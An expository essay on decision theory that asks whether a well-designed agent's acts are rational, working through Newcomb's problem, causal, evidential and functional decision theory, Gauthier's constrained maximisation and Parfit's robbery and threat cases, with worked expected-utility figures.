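# Whether a Successful Design Makes an Agent's Behaviour Rational

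## The designer's question and the agent's question

In decision theory, the study of rational choice, theorists usually take the agent's position and try to work out which of the acts open to it is rational, given its beliefs and aims. Anyone who makes agents faces a different question. An engineer who writes the control program for a delivery robot chooses the program once, and it then determines the robot's turns in thousands of streets she will never see. She wants to know which robot would best serve her aims. The robot's question, if it is sophisticated enough to have one, is what to do at this junction, given what it has observed and what it is trying to achieve.

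The engineer chooses from the designer's standpoint and the robot from the agent's. The two standpoints usually agree, since an agent that chooses badly by its own standards seldom does its maker much good. When they conflict, philosophers disagree about what is rational. Some hold that an act is rational if it comes from the best design. Others think that the best design may sometimes act irrationally. A third group doubts that "rational" means anything unless the standpoint is specified.

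### Two choice problems

Both questions involve calculating expected utility, which is the average value of an option's possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* introduces the idea with a student deciding whether to study for an exam. He reasons that studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass or fail, so he should not study. This reasoning is mistaken because it ignores that studying changes his probability of passing. Suppose, using invented figures, that passing adds 100 to his utility, the effort of studying subtracts 10, and his chance of passing is 0.9 if he studies and 0.4 if he does not. Then the expected utility of studying is 0.9 × 100 − 10 = 80, and that of not studying is 0.4 × 100 = 40.

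In general, an agent with an act *a* open to it works out

EU(*a*) = Σ P(*s* if *a*) × U(*s* and *a*)

where the sum runs over the possible states of the world *s*. P stands for the agent's own credences (its degrees of belief, from 0 to 1) in the light of everything it has observed so far, and U for how much the agent itself values each outcome. It picks the act with the highest total.

The designer ranks policies. A policy is a rule that fixes an act for every situation the agent might meet, so a single policy settles what the robot does at a red light, in a flood and when a child steps into the road. For each policy π the designer works out

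V(π) = Σ Q(*w*) × W(π in *w*)

Here *w* ranges over the environments the agent might enter, Q gives the designer's probabilities for them when building the agent, and W measures how well things go in *w* for an agent with policy π, by the designer's standard. V(π) is the policy's design success. A designer with a small machine compares only the programs that the machine can run, and computer scientists call the best of those boundedly optimal.

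### Where the answers come apart

The two sums can differ in their values (W against U), in their probabilities (Q against P) and in what they rank. They can also differ because what happens in *w* may include the reactions of other people who notice what sort of agent they are dealing with, a difference the notation partly obscures.

Different aims are the simplest source of conflict. Parents may bring up a daughter to be careful with money so that she will be secure at sixty, when at twenty she wants to see the world. A designer may even deliberately give an agent aims that differ from her own. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz's *On Functional Decision Theory* describes a prisoner, Twinky, who has to decide whether to confess while her clone makes the same decision in another cell. If both confess, each gets five years, and if both stay silent, each gets one. If only one confesses, she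 goes free and the other gets ten. A selfish Twinky confesses, because she does better that way whatever the clone does, so two selfish prisoners get five years each. Now suppose Twinky cares about the clone's sentence as much as her own. If the clone stays silent, Twinky's silence reduces their combined sentence from ten years to two, and if the clone confesses, the total is ten either way. So a designer who only wanted a short sentence for Twinky might do well to build her and the clone to care about each other's sentences as much as their own.

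An agent may know things that the designer did not. A recipe writer sets the baking time at forty minutes, and the cook, who can see the cake, takes it out at thirty. The designer may also know things that the agent never learns. In a review of José Luis Bermúdez's *Decision Theory and Rationality*, Buchak (2009) discusses his distinction between using decision theory to guide one's own action, to assess somebody else's, and to explain or predict it. A theory that guides action has to work through the agent's own beliefs, as she reads him, whereas a person assessing the agent from outside may have information that the agent cannot use in deliberation, and designers are often in this position.

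Choosing among policies can also give a different result from choosing among acts. Parents who enforce an eight o'clock bedtime may have a calmer year than parents who argue each evening's bedtime on its merits, even if another half hour would do no harm on a given evening. But if the designer and agent share their aims and probabilities, and the rule can be as detailed as one likes, then in ordinary cases the best policy is a list of the best acts, one for each situation. The two choices can differ when the rule has to be coarse because memory or time is limited, or when the situations an agent meets depend on what its rule would have it do in them.

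That dependence often arises because other people respond to the agent's disposition. A disposition is a lasting tendency to act in a certain way. Others may detect it and respond to it, so it can have effects that none of the acts it produces would have. A shopkeeper known to prosecute every thief loses a day in court each time he does it, but few people steal from him. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) give figures for a similar case in *Functional Decision Theory*. A blackmailer demands $1,000 and threatens to reveal a secret that would cost the victim $1,000,000 if it came out. She predicts her victims very well and threatens only those she expects to pay. An agent disposed to pay therefore always receives the threat and loses $1,000. An agent disposed to refuse receives it only when the blackmailer misjudges her. If that happens with a probability of 0.0009, the agent loses $900 on average,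 so by this measure the designer slightly prefers the refuser. But an agent who has already received the threat, and who cares only about the money, must choose between losing $1,000 and losing $1,000,000.

### Natural selection as an as-if designer

The designer need not be a person. Under natural selection, heritable traits that lead to more surviving offspring become more common over generations, and the results can look so well fitted to a purpose that biologists find it convenient to talk as if someone had chosen them. Natural selection is then an as-if designer, with reproductive success in place of W and the frequencies of the situations that ancestors met in place of Q.

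Natural selection only resembles a designer. It has no intentions or foresight, and a trait is common today because of what it did for past bearers in past surroundings, which may have been very different. Selection also never compared all the possible designs, since only the variants that happened to arise competed. And organisms need not want what the as-if designer "wants". A person with a sweet tooth wants cake without any thought of her descendants.

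Schwarz makes a similar point about evolution. He notes that situations like the blackmail case and the twins' dilemma have arguably been common in our evolutionary history, so one might expect selection to have produced people who refuse threats and cooperate against their own interest. He answers that selection could have led to the same behaviour by changing what people care about, without changing how they decide. A proud person would rather see the blackmailer ruined than pay, and a sympathetic person cares what happens to her twin.

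### Causal and evidential decision theory

Decision theorists interpret the expression P(*s* if *a*) in the agent's formula in two ways. If a coin of unknown bias lands heads, that is evidence that it will land heads on the next toss, but it does not cause that result. Acts can likewise be evidence for states of the world that they do not cause.

According to evidential decision theory (EDT), one should choose the act that would be the best news about the outcome. The probability in the formula is the ordinary conditional probability, P(*s* and *a*) divided by P(*a*). According to causal decision theory (CDT), one should choose the act whose causal effects have the highest expected utility. David Lewis's version, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents it, replaces the states with hypotheses *K*, each a full account of how the things the agent cares about depend causally on what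 it does now. An act's expected utility is Σ P(*K*) × U(*K* and *a*). The credence in each *K* stays the same whichever act the agent is considering, so an act's expected utility is no higher merely because the act is evidence for a favourable *K*.

The standard illustration is an imaginary world in which a lesion causes both a love of smoking and lung cancer, while smoking is harmless. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, 99 per cent of people with the lesion get cancer, as do 1 per cent of people without it. An agent who enjoys smoking will smoke if she follows CDT, but will abstain if she follows the simplest reading of EDT, because smoking would be evidence that she has the lesion. Many defenders of EDT reject that reading. They argue that an agent who already feels the craving learns nothing more from giving in to it. Yudkowsky and Soares also call the problem badly confused.

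People use the names of these theories both for a criterion of rightness, which is a claim about what makes a decision rational, and for a decision procedure, which is the method an agent actually uses to decide. In chess, one might say that a move is right if no other move leads to a better result against perfect play, but hardly any player finds moves by checking that. Similarly, someone who accepts CDT as a criterion can still build a machine that never calculates causal expected utility, if that machine would have better effects than one that does. An engineer installs a procedure, and one of the main points in dispute is whether the procedure's success is also evidence about the criterion.

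### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised the best-known case in which the two standpoints conflict, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. An agent faces two boxes, a transparent one that holds $1,000 and an opaque one that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). A reliable predictor has already forecast the choice. She put the million in the opaque box if she expected one-boxing and left it empty if she expected two-boxing. The agent knows all this.

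| | Predictor expected one-boxing | Predictor expected two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The designer wants her program to earn as much money as possible, and she installs it before the predictor makes a forecast. Let *q* be the predictor's accuracy, which is the same for both kinds of program. A one-boxing program finds the million with probability *q*, so it earns *q* × $1,000,000 on average. A two-boxing program finds the million only when the predictor errs, but it always collects the thousand, so it earns (1 − *q*) × $1,000,000 + $1,000 on average. The one-boxing program therefore earns more on average when 2,000,000 × *q* > 1,001,000, or *q* > 0.5005.

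| Predictor's accuracy | One-boxing program | Two-boxing program |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | $500,000 | $501,000 |
| 0.5005 | $500,500 | $500,500 |
| 0.75 | $750,000 | $251,000 |
| 0.99 | $990,000 | $11,000 |

A designer with these aims would prefer the one-boxer even if the predictor were only a little better than a coin toss.

The agent chooses later, when the predictor has gone. Let *p* be its credence that the opaque box is full. For an agent who follows CDT, one-boxing is worth *p* × $1,000,000 and two-boxing is worth $1,000 more, whatever *p* is, so it takes both boxes. An agent who follows EDT treats its own choice as evidence about the prediction. If the predictor is right 99 per cent of the time, this agent calculates $990,000 for one-boxing and $11,000 for two-boxing, the same figures as the designer's, and takes only the opaque box.

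The disagreement can persist when everyone accepts the same facts. In *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981), Lewis traced it to the two sides' reliance on different kinds of conditional sentence, both of which an agent can believe. One-boxers rely on "if I take one box, I will be a millionaire". Two-boxers, including Lewis, rely on the conditional that if they took only one box, they would be a thousand dollars poorer than they will be after taking both.

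How sharply the two standpoints conflict depends partly on when the designer acts, which the usual telling leaves out. In *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) ask what an agent would have wanted to commit itself to before it faced the problem, which is in effect the designer's question asked by the agent about itself. They note that if the predictor works from the agent's DNA at birth, someone who reasons causally at any later date will still favour two-boxing, because by then no commitment can affect the forecast. Similarly, an engineer who reprograms a robot after the predictor has scanned it can no more affect the forecast than the robot can.

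The agent's beliefs about its own situation also matter. Suppose the predictor makes her forecast by simulating the agent, and the agent cannot tell whether it is the simulation or the original. If it gives each possibility a credence of one half, and cares in both cases about what the original receives, the causal expected value of one-boxing exceeds that of two-boxing by 0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500. An agent with these beliefs can therefore follow CDT and take one box. Cooper and colleagues prove that beliefs of this general sort can lead a CDT agent to follow the best policy in a wide class of problems, though not in some where the forecast changes abruptly with small changes in the agent's policy.

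### The transparent version

In a variant that Yudkowsky and Soares credit to Gary Drescher, both boxes are transparent, so the agent sees what they contain before choosing. The predictor puts the million in the second box if and only if she expects that the agent, on seeing both boxes full, would leave the thousand behind.

Almost nothing changes for the designer. Suppose two programs take both boxes when the second is empty and differ only in what they do when it is full. If the predictor is right 99 per cent of the time, the program that leaves the thousand earns 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010 on average. The program that takes both earns 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000.

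An agent that sees a full box knows it can have either $1,001,000 or $1,000,000. Under CDT it still takes both boxes. Under EDT it now does too, because once it has seen the million, its choice is no longer evidence about whether the million is there. Under functional decision theory, the rival that Yudkowsky and Soares propose, an agent chooses as if selecting the output of its decision procedure wherever anyone runs or predicts it, and it leaves the $1,000. Of a thousand programs that would take both boxes, about ten see the million, and each of those collects $1,001,000. Of a thousand that would leave the $1,000, about 990 see the million, and each of those gives up $1,000 it can see.

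## The view that a successful design makes its acts rational

Some philosophers think that an agent who sees the million in the second box and leaves the thousand dollars behind acts rationally. They judge the act by the disposition or decision procedure that produces it, and agents who would leave the thousand usually find the million.

The best-known argument of this kind is about promises. In *Leviathan* (1651), Thomas Hobbes imagines a "Foole" who is happy to make agreements but sees no reason to keep one when breaking it would benefit him more. The philosopher David Gauthier tries to answer the Foole in *Morals by Agreement* (1986). He grants the Foole that practical reason serves only the agent's own aims, then tries to show that if it is rational to make an agreement, it is also rational to keep it.

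### Constrained and straightforward maximisers

Suppose two traders in distant towns agree to swap goods by post. They will never deal with each other again, no court will enforce the agreement, and each must decide whether to send his goods before he knows whether the other has sent his. Utility is measured on a scale from 0 to 1. A trader who receives goods and sends nothing gets 1, and the other gets 0. Each gets 2/3 if both send their goods and 1/3 if neither does. In the table, the first number in each pair is the first trader's utility.

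| | Second trader sends | Second trader keeps |
|---|---|---|
| First trader sends | 2/3, 2/3 | 0, 1 |
| First trader keeps | 1, 0 | 1/3, 1/3 |

Whatever the other does, a trader gains 1/3 by keeping his goods. If both reason this way, each gets 1/3, when each could have had 2/3. Game theorists call any situation with this structure a prisoner's dilemma.

Mintoff (1993) explains in *Rational Intention, Rational Action* that Gauthier responds by asking what type of agent it is best to be. A straightforward maximiser does whatever has the highest expected utility for him, given what he expects others to do, so he keeps an agreement only when keeping it has higher expected utility than breaking it. A constrained maximiser cooperates with people she expects to cooperate, as long as the terms are close to those of a fair bargain and she expects to do better than she would if nobody cooperated.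 With anyone else, she acts as a straightforward maximiser would.

Gauthier then imagines an agent choosing between the two dispositions before any deal has come up. Sobel (2020), in *Straight Versus Constrained Maximization*, describes two competing arguments about this choice. Let *r* be the share of constrained maximisers in the population. A defender of straightforward maximisation might reason that this share of the people he meets will send their goods and the rest will not. A straightforward maximiser would then expect *r* × 1 + (1 − *r*) × 1/3. A constrained maximiser would expect *r* × 2/3 + (1 − *r*) × 1/3, which is less whenever *r* is above zero.

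Gauthier rejects this argument because it treats other people's behaviour as fixed. Constrained maximisers send goods only to people they trust. If dispositions are transparent, so that others can read them without error, nobody sends anything to a straightforward maximiser, and he gets 1/3 every time. A constrained maximiser gets 2/3 when she deals with another constrained maximiser and 1/3 otherwise, so she averages (1 + *r*)/3, where *r* is the proportion of constrained maximisers. In an evenly divided population, she expects 1/2 and he expects 1/3. They do equally well only if *r* is zero.

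### When others can only partly read a disposition

Real people are not transparent, and a straightforward maximiser may be good at looking honest. Gauthier therefore also considers "translucent" people, whose dispositions others can judge more accurately than by guessing, but not with certainty. Let *p* be the chance that two constrained maximisers who meet recognise each other and cooperate. Let *q* be the chance that, when a constrained maximiser meets a straightforward one, she fails to recognise his disposition but he recognises hers and exploits her. Otherwise, neither cooperates and each gets 1/3.

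A constrained maximiser meets another with probability *r*, and if they recognise each other her utility rises from 1/3 to 2/3. She meets a straightforward maximiser with probability 1 − *r*, and if he exploits her it falls from 1/3 to 0. Her expected utility is therefore

1/3 + *rp* × 1/3 − (1 − *r*)*q* × 1/3

A straightforward maximiser gets 1/3 unless he finds a victim, which happens with probability *rq* and raises his utility to 1. He expects

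1/3 + *rq* × 2/3

Taking 1/3 from both expressions and multiplying by 3 shows that constraint pays when *rp* − (1 − *r*)*q* > 2*rq*. Collecting the terms in *q* gives *rp* > (1 + *r*)*q*, or

*p*/*q* > (1 + *r*)/*r*

The result agrees with Gauthier's general condition, which Esmaeili (2021) quotes in *Prisoner's Dilemma in Maximization constrained*. Gauthier assigns a utility of 1 to exploiting someone, 0 to being exploited, *C* to mutual cooperation and *N* to non-cooperation. He requires *p*/*q* to exceed (1 − *N*)/(*C* − *N*) + (1 − *r*)*N*/[*r*(*C* − *N*)]. With *C* = 2/3 and *N* = 1/3, this becomes 2 + (1 − *r*)/*r*, which equals (1 + *r*)/*r*.

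| Share of constrained maximisers (*r*) | *p*/*q* must exceed |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 11 |
| 0.25 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 3 |
| 0.9 | 2.11 |

In an evenly divided population, then, recognition has to be more than three times as likely as exploitation. Suppose constrained maximisers recognise each other two times in three and straightforward maximisers exploit them one time in five. The ratio is 3.33, and constrained maximisers do slightly better, with an expected utility of 0.411 against 0.400. If straightforward maximisers deceive slightly better and succeed one time in four, the ratio falls to 2.67 and constrained maximisers do worse, with 0.403 against 0.417. Where only one person in ten is a constrained maximiser, constraint fails even with perfect mutual recognition unless the chance of exploitation is below 1/11.

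So whether constraint benefits an agent depends on how honest the population is and how well its members judge character. Gauthier accepts this and concludes that people have reason to get better at telling the sincere from the insincere. If constraint looks like a mistake to someone who has never tried to develop that ability, Gauthier thinks their neglect is irrational, rather than constraint itself.

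The definition of a constrained maximiser also needs repair. Mintoff points out that if each trader will send his goods only if he expects the other to send, this doesn't settle whether either will. They may both wait for ever, even if each can read the other perfectly. One could instead define a constrained maximiser as someone who cooperates with anyone she believes to be a constrained maximiser, but that definition is circular. Mintoff discusses a solution by the philosopher Richmond Campbell, which starts from a game in which the traders move in turn. Each looks for a readiness in the other to send goods back after receiving some. Straightforward maximisers lack this readiness, and it can be defined without mentioning constrained maximisers, so people can use it to pick out suitable partners without circularity.

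A harder question is whether *r* can stay fixed while an agent chooses its disposition. Gauthier's agents treat each other as rational choosers when deciding whether to cooperate, but as part of a fixed background when deciding what sort of agent to be. Mintoff finds this inconsistent. Franssen (1994) reaches a similar conclusion in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*. He thinks the argument works for one rational actor entering a population of simple rule-followers, but that two rational actors facing each other will both choose constraint only under very demanding assumptions.

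This objection matters more to Gauthier than to some designers. An engineer who adds one trading program to a market of existing programs can measure *r*, *p* and *q* and do the calculation. But Gauthier wants to show that rational people in general would be constrained maximisers, and their choices determine *r*.

### From the disposition to the act

The Foole could accept all this arithmetic and agree that he would do well to be a constrained maximiser, but still think it rational to keep his own goods once the other trader's parcel is in the post. Gauthier therefore needs a principle that connects the rationality of the disposition to the rationality of the act.

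Duncan MacIntosh, in *Two Gauthiers?*, outlines the argument as follows. It is rational to acquire the disposition to cooperate with similar people because it gives one the highest utility one can practically attain in dealing with them. Once one has it, it is rational to cooperate with them. On the usual theory, a choice is rational if it maximises the agent's expected utility. Gauthier applies that test to dispositions instead, and counts a choice as rational if it expresses a rational disposition. On this principle, a trader who sends his goods is rational even though he gives up 1/3 that he could have kept.

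The principle does not require anyone to have chosen a disposition. Gauthier calls that choice a "heuristic device" for expressing the requirement that a rational disposition maximise utility. A woman whose parents brought her up to keep her word can therefore meet the requirement even if she has never thought about the alternatives. For the same reason, Gauthier's argument applies to agents whose dispositions come from a designer.

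The argument relies partly on transparency. The Foole wants to have the constrained maximiser's disposition until the other parcel is in the post, and then act as a straightforward maximiser. But a person who will do that is already a straightforward maximiser, and if people are transparent, their partners will see this. So nobody can get the benefits of the disposition without being ready to act on it. *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality* (Parfit 2001) reports that Gauthier later weakened the principle, but the original version is the clearest statement of the view.

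Some game theorists think that cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma is irrational by definition, because a player's payoffs record what she would choose. Sugden, in *On David Gauthier's Theories of Coordination and Cooperation*, avoids this conclusion by letting the payoffs stand for what each player would choose if she alone determined the outcome. In that sense, a trader may prefer receiving goods for nothing to an honest exchange. This leaves open what he should do when another rational person is involved, so Gauthier can defend cooperation as rational without contradicting himself, though he may still be wrong.

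MacIntosh connects disposition and act differently. In *Preference's Progress* (1991) he proposes that an act is rational if it maximises the satisfaction of rational preferences, and that preferences are rational if acquiring them was the best way to satisfy the preferences one had before. His trader would come to want to deal honestly with honest people, and would then send his goods because he wanted to. Unlike Gauthier's trader, he would not be acting against his preferences. This change of preferences resembles Schwarz's suggestion that a designer could build Twinky to care about her clone.

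### McClennen's resolute choice

The philosopher Edward McClennen also thinks it can be rational to carry out a plan when breaking it would serve the agent better at the time. In *Constrained Maximization and Resolute Choice*, he discusses Gauthier's comparison of the two dispositions and considers how an agent with unchanged preferences could be led by reasoning to cooperate.

Suppose a trader's partner will send goods only if he is confident of getting something back. For a fee worth 0.1 in utility, a notary will hold the trader's goods and guarantee their delivery. A naive trader plans to send his goods, then changes his mind. His partner predicts this and sends nothing, so the naive trader gets 1/3. A sophisticated trader foresees that he would change his mind, so he pays the notary and gets 2/3 − 0.1, or about 0.57. A resolute trader plans to send his goods and sends them because that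 was the plan. If his partner can tell that he is resolute, he gets the full 2/3 without paying the notary.

The sophisticated trader treats his later self almost as another person, whose behaviour he can predict and constrain but not settle by deciding. He assumes that he will later compare the remaining options as though the decision problem began at that point. Decision theorists call this assumption separability, and McClennen rejects it. He argues that an agent who accepts separability will sometimes pay for precautions, or miss gains altogether, when a resolute agent with the same preferences would not. The resolute agent therefore does better by standards they share.

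McClennen's agent needs no mechanism that forces it to act against its judgement. It is free to break its plan at every stage, but it keeps to the plan because it regards having adopted a good one as a reason to follow it. The agent must, however, have made a plan or at least had a chance to make one. If a predictor forecast someone's choice before she had ever heard of such problems, it is less clear what she should be resolute about.

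### How functional decision theory works

Agents who follow FDT need no earlier plan because, according to Yudkowsky and Soares, they can "adopt the optimal predisposition on the fly". Such an agent selects the output of its decision procedure, a mathematical function that turns beliefs, aims and observations into an act by fixed rules. The same function may be running elsewhere, much as two calculators can work out the same sum. If both calculators work properly, they show the same answer even though neither affects the other.

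Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate the procedure with a prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays against her psychological twin. Each receives $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector receives $1,001,000 and the cooperator nothing. They choose in separate rooms without communicating, and both know that they reason in the same way.

An agent following FDT first works out where her decision function is running, which includes her own deliberation and her twin's. She then supposes that the function outputs "cooperate" on this problem. Since both of them are computing it, she has to suppose that both cooperate, which gives her $1,000,000. Next she supposes that the function outputs "defect", in which case both defect and she receives $1,000. She never considers the outcomes in which one cooperates and the other defects, because they would require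 the same function to give two answers to the same question. She compares $1,000,000 with $1,000 and cooperates. Her twin goes through the same steps and also cooperates.

An agent following CDT reasons as she would in Newcomb's problem. Whatever her twin does, she gets $1,000 more by defecting, so both defect and each receives $1,000.

Soares and Levinstein (2017), in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, describe the causal calculation in a notation that makes the difference precise. The agent has a diagram of what depends on what, and "do(*X* = *x*)" means setting one variable in it to a value and changing only what lies downstream. The causal expected utility of an act *a* is then

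Σ P(*s* | do(*Act* = *a*)) × U(*s* and *a*)

For FDT, one puts the output of the decision function into the diagram and sets that instead:

Σ P(*s* | do(*Output* = *a*)) × U(*s* and *a*)

The agent's physical act does not affect the twin's choice, so it stays the same in the causal calculation. But her choice does depend on the output of the decision function, a relation that Yudkowsky and Soares call subjunctive dependence.

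EDT would also lead both twins to cooperate, since each twin's cooperation is evidence that the other will cooperate too. Soares and Levinstein use a blackmail case to separate the two theories. An agent has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest and accurate predictor knows whether the rumour is true. He writes to her if and only if either there are no termites and she will pay him $1,000 on receiving the letter, or there are termites and she will not pay. The letter tells her all this.

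Once the letter arrives, paying would mean that the house is sound. An agent following EDT therefore compares losing $1,000 with losing $1,000,000, and pays. An agent following FDT refuses, because no output of her decision function affects whether the house has termites. Suppose one house in a hundred has them. Agents who refuse receive letters only when their house has termites, and lose 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,000 on average. Agents who pay have termites just as often but also send the predictor $1,000 whenever their house is sound, so they lose $10,990 on average.

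Soares and Levinstein acknowledge that the procedure depends on two ideas that nobody has fully worked out. The first is what would follow if the agent's function had a different output from the one it actually has. If the function in fact outputs "cooperate", the supposition that it outputs "defect" is false in the same way as a wrong answer to a sum, and FDT still needs to reason from it. The second is when two processes are similar enough to count as running the same function. Exact copies clearly do, but it is harder to say whether this is true of a prisoner who reasons in nearly the same way as the agent.

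### The common argument

Gauthier, McClennen and the defenders of FDT disagree about what an agent should adopt, but they argue for it in the same way. A norm of rational choice is supposed to help an agent achieve its aims. If people who follow one norm predictably do worse by their own aims than they would have by following another, the norm is defective. And since an act always comes from some disposition, no agent could have had the better disposition and also performed the act that the defective norm favours. If a rational agent would have the better disposition, it would also perform the act that goes with it.

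In 2018 the philosopher Preston Greene generalised this way of arguing into what he calls "success-first" decision theory. Many philosophers test a theory of choice by checking whether its verdicts on particular cases seem right. Greene proposes testing theories more like hypotheses, by how well the agents who use them fare. A theory has to do well in other problems as well as Newcomb's. EDT's followers get rich in Newcomb's problem, but their success does not carry over to other problems, so Greene does not conclude that EDT is correct.

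Yudkowsky and Soares use a similar measure, the average utility that agents can expect if they face a problem repeatedly. By that measure, the best agent takes one box in Newcomb's problem and smokes in the smoking lesion case. They argue that the two cases call for different treatment even by the causal standards of an agent who follows CDT. Such an agent would eagerly accept a chance to bind herself to take one box before the predictor makes the forecast, but she would refuse a chance to bind herself not to smoke, because abstaining would do nothing for her health.

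Soares and Levinstein give an example in which the defect costs only a dollar. Death tells a woman in Damascus that he is coming for her tomorrow. He predicted yesterday which city she would be in, he is never wrong, and he must go where he predicted. She can stay, or pay $1 to flee to Aleppo, and she values her life at $1,000. If she follows CDT, she thinks fleeing would save her when she is sure she will stay, and thinks staying would save her when she is sure she will flee. On the version of CDT that Soares and Levinstein consider, her credence that she will stay stabilises only at 0.5005, where the options look equally good to her. They assume she then chooses by flipping a coin with that bias. She flees about half the time and always dies, so she wastes about fifty cents on average. If she follows FDT, she stays and keeps the dollar, because Death will be waiting whichever output her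 decision function has.

The problem can arise even among people who want the same thing. Sugden describes two footballers who must choose, without time to speak, whether to play the ball left or right. They have a 10 per cent chance of scoring if both choose left, an 11 per cent chance if both choose right, and no chance otherwise. Their coach tells them both to play right. One objects that right is best for him only if his team-mate also plays right, and that the coach has given his team-mate no better reason to do so than he has given him. The objection is sound under the usual theory. The economist Thomas Schelling, whom Sugden compares with Gauthier, would say that the players need some rule to succeed, so it is rational to follow the best one they can find, however they justify it.

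An obvious worry is that someone can always set up a situation that rewards a silly norm. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a predictor who gives money only to people who choose whichever option comes first in the alphabet. Alphabetical choosers would do well there, but nobody concludes that they are rational. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that this predictor rewards a particular way of deciding, whereas the predictor in Newcomb's problem responds only to what the agent will do. Anyone can get the million by predictably taking one box, however they reach that decision. The common argument must therefore restrict which situations count, and its conclusion depends on how well that restriction can be defended.

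The view also depends on a step from rational agents to rational acts. Darwall (2022), discussing a debate between Gauthier and Derek Parfit, observes that disputes about rational conduct often come from deeper disagreement about how rational action, rational agency and the good are related. If one first asks what a rational agent is like and then defines a rational act as what such an agent does, the common argument is hard to resist. Someone who thinks that acts must be judged by their own standard can agree that every act comes from a disposition and still ask whether a particular act was rational.

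### Armstrong's pragmatic version

The original FDT still lacks a general account of when two algorithms are the same, and an account of what would follow if a mathematical function had a different output. In 2026 the decision theorist Stuart Armstrong proposed a "pragmatic" FDT that needs neither. He asks only whether the agent can find a reliable correspondence between its own decision process and something else in the world, and gain by acting on it.

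The correspondence is an isomorphism. Two functions *f* and *g* are isomorphic if some reversible relabelling φ of inputs and outputs turns one into the other, so that *g*(φ(*x*)) = φ(*f*(*x*)) for every input *x*. The philosopher William MacAskill had objected to FDT with the example of a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign when an ordinary one would not, and omits it when an ordinary one would show it. He argued that there is no fact about whether the two run the same algorithm, since that depends on what one takes the minus sign to mean. For Armstrong this does not matter, because one calculator's answer can be worked out from the other's answer to the same input by adding or removing the minus sign. The relabelling can also be partial. For example, two negotiators may be isomorphic only in how they respond to a low offer.

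A pragmatic agent first calculates what it would do under CDT and the expected utility of doing so. It then looks for likely isomorphisms between its decision process and other parts of the world. For each one, it works out which policy would be best if adopting it also fixed what the corresponding process does, allowing for the chance that the isomorphism is not real. If the best policy it finds has a higher expected utility than the CDT option, it adopts that policy. Otherwise it does what CDT recommends.

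In the twins' dilemma, the causal option is to defect, which is worth $1,000 if the twin also defects. The obvious isomorphism matches the agent's cooperation with her twin's. Suppose she gives a probability of *k* to this isomorphism being real, and thinks that her twin will defect if it is not. Cooperating is then worth *k* × $1,000,000, which is more than $1,000 whenever *k* exceeds 0.001. She does not need to settle whether her twin is running exactly the same function, because a one per cent chance that the isomorphism is real is more than enough.

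Armstrong's agent should estimate *k* empirically. She can compare the code of two programs, or feed both a wide range of inputs and try to make them disagree. She can also test a predictor's claim to a good record. She needs to know how the predictor works, too. In one version of Newcomb's problem, the forecast comes from a gene that correlates 99.9 per cent with taking both boxes. The agent takes both, since nothing suggests that her gene would change with her decision. If the predictor simulates her instead, she takes one box. If she could tell for certain whether she was the simulation, she would take one box if she was and both if she wasn't.

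This makes the recommendations more definite, but they depend on what the agent can discover. Two agents with the same aims may rationally act differently because one is better at finding isomorphisms. An agent that overlooks a useful one falls back on CDT and loses the advantages claimed for the original theory. Armstrong thinks no limited agent can avoid this entirely. He also admits that a predictor who rewarded agents for choosing their second-best policy would defeat his version.

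When a predictor responds to what an agent would do in a situation that may never arise, Armstrong thinks the problem has become a game, and a good policy in a game may lose badly in an unlikely case. Critics look at the case where the agent loses and call the act irrational, while defenders look at the whole policy. Armstrong favours the policy, but he doubts that the word "rational" settles which side is correct, and so he gives up something else that mattered to Gauthier.

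## The view that a rational design can produce irrational acts

The philosopher Derek Parfit agreed with Gauthier that people can benefit from a disposition that sometimes makes them act against their own interests. But he thought those acts could still be irrational. On his view, a designer may have excellent reasons to build a certain kind of agent, and the agent may have no good reason to do some of the things it does as a result.

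### The robbery

Parfit's best-known example, in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), is "Schelling's Answer to Armed Robbery". A robber breaks into a man's house and hears him phone the police, who will need at least fifteen minutes to get there. The robber tells the man to open the safe that holds his gold, and threatens to start shooting the man's children unless the man hands over the gold within five minutes. If the man opens the safe, the robber may kill the whole family anyway, so that nobody can describe his car. If the man refuses, the robber may shoot a child to show that he is serious.

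The man has a drug that makes anyone who takes it very irrational for a short time. He drinks some, and within seconds he is asking the robber to kill his children because he loves them. Threats and torture no longer work on him, so the robber can't get the safe open. The robber also has less reason to worry that the man will remember his number plate, so his best option is to leave.

Taking the drug was rational, because it gave the family their best chance. Parfit thinks the man still acts irrationally while under its influence. Gauthier disagrees. He argues that the man's crazy behaviour convinces the robber that threats are useless, so it benefits the man and is rational on anyone's view.

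In *Bombs and Coconuts*, Parfit therefore changes the story. The robber now sees the man take the drug and already knows what it does, so the man has no need to act crazily. Before the robber leaves, the man still beats his children because he loves them and burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them. These acts only do harm, but they are rational on Gauthier's principle because they come from a state that it is in the man's interests to be in. Even David Hume, who put very few limits on what a person could rationally want, required a rational agent to be trying to achieve his aims, and this man is trying to frustrate his own.

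The revised story is a strong objection to Gauthier's principle, but a weaker one to FDT. The robber leaves because he can't get the safe open, and he doesn't care what happens to the manuscripts. The best policy would be to keep the safe shut and otherwise act normally. The man burns his manuscripts only because the drug does more than make him keep the safe shut, and a defender of FDT can agree that burning them is irrational. Both views face a harder case when the harmful act is part of the policy that others respond to.

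### Threats that fail

In Parfit's other main case, two men live on a desert island, and each can read the other's dispositions. The first keeps threatening to explode a bomb, hoping to make the second his slave. The second can stay free only by becoming someone who ignores threats, whatever the consequences, and he does. Then the first man has a momentary lapse and threatens to blow them both to pieces unless he gets a coconut. If the second man acts on his disposition and ignores the threat, they will both die.

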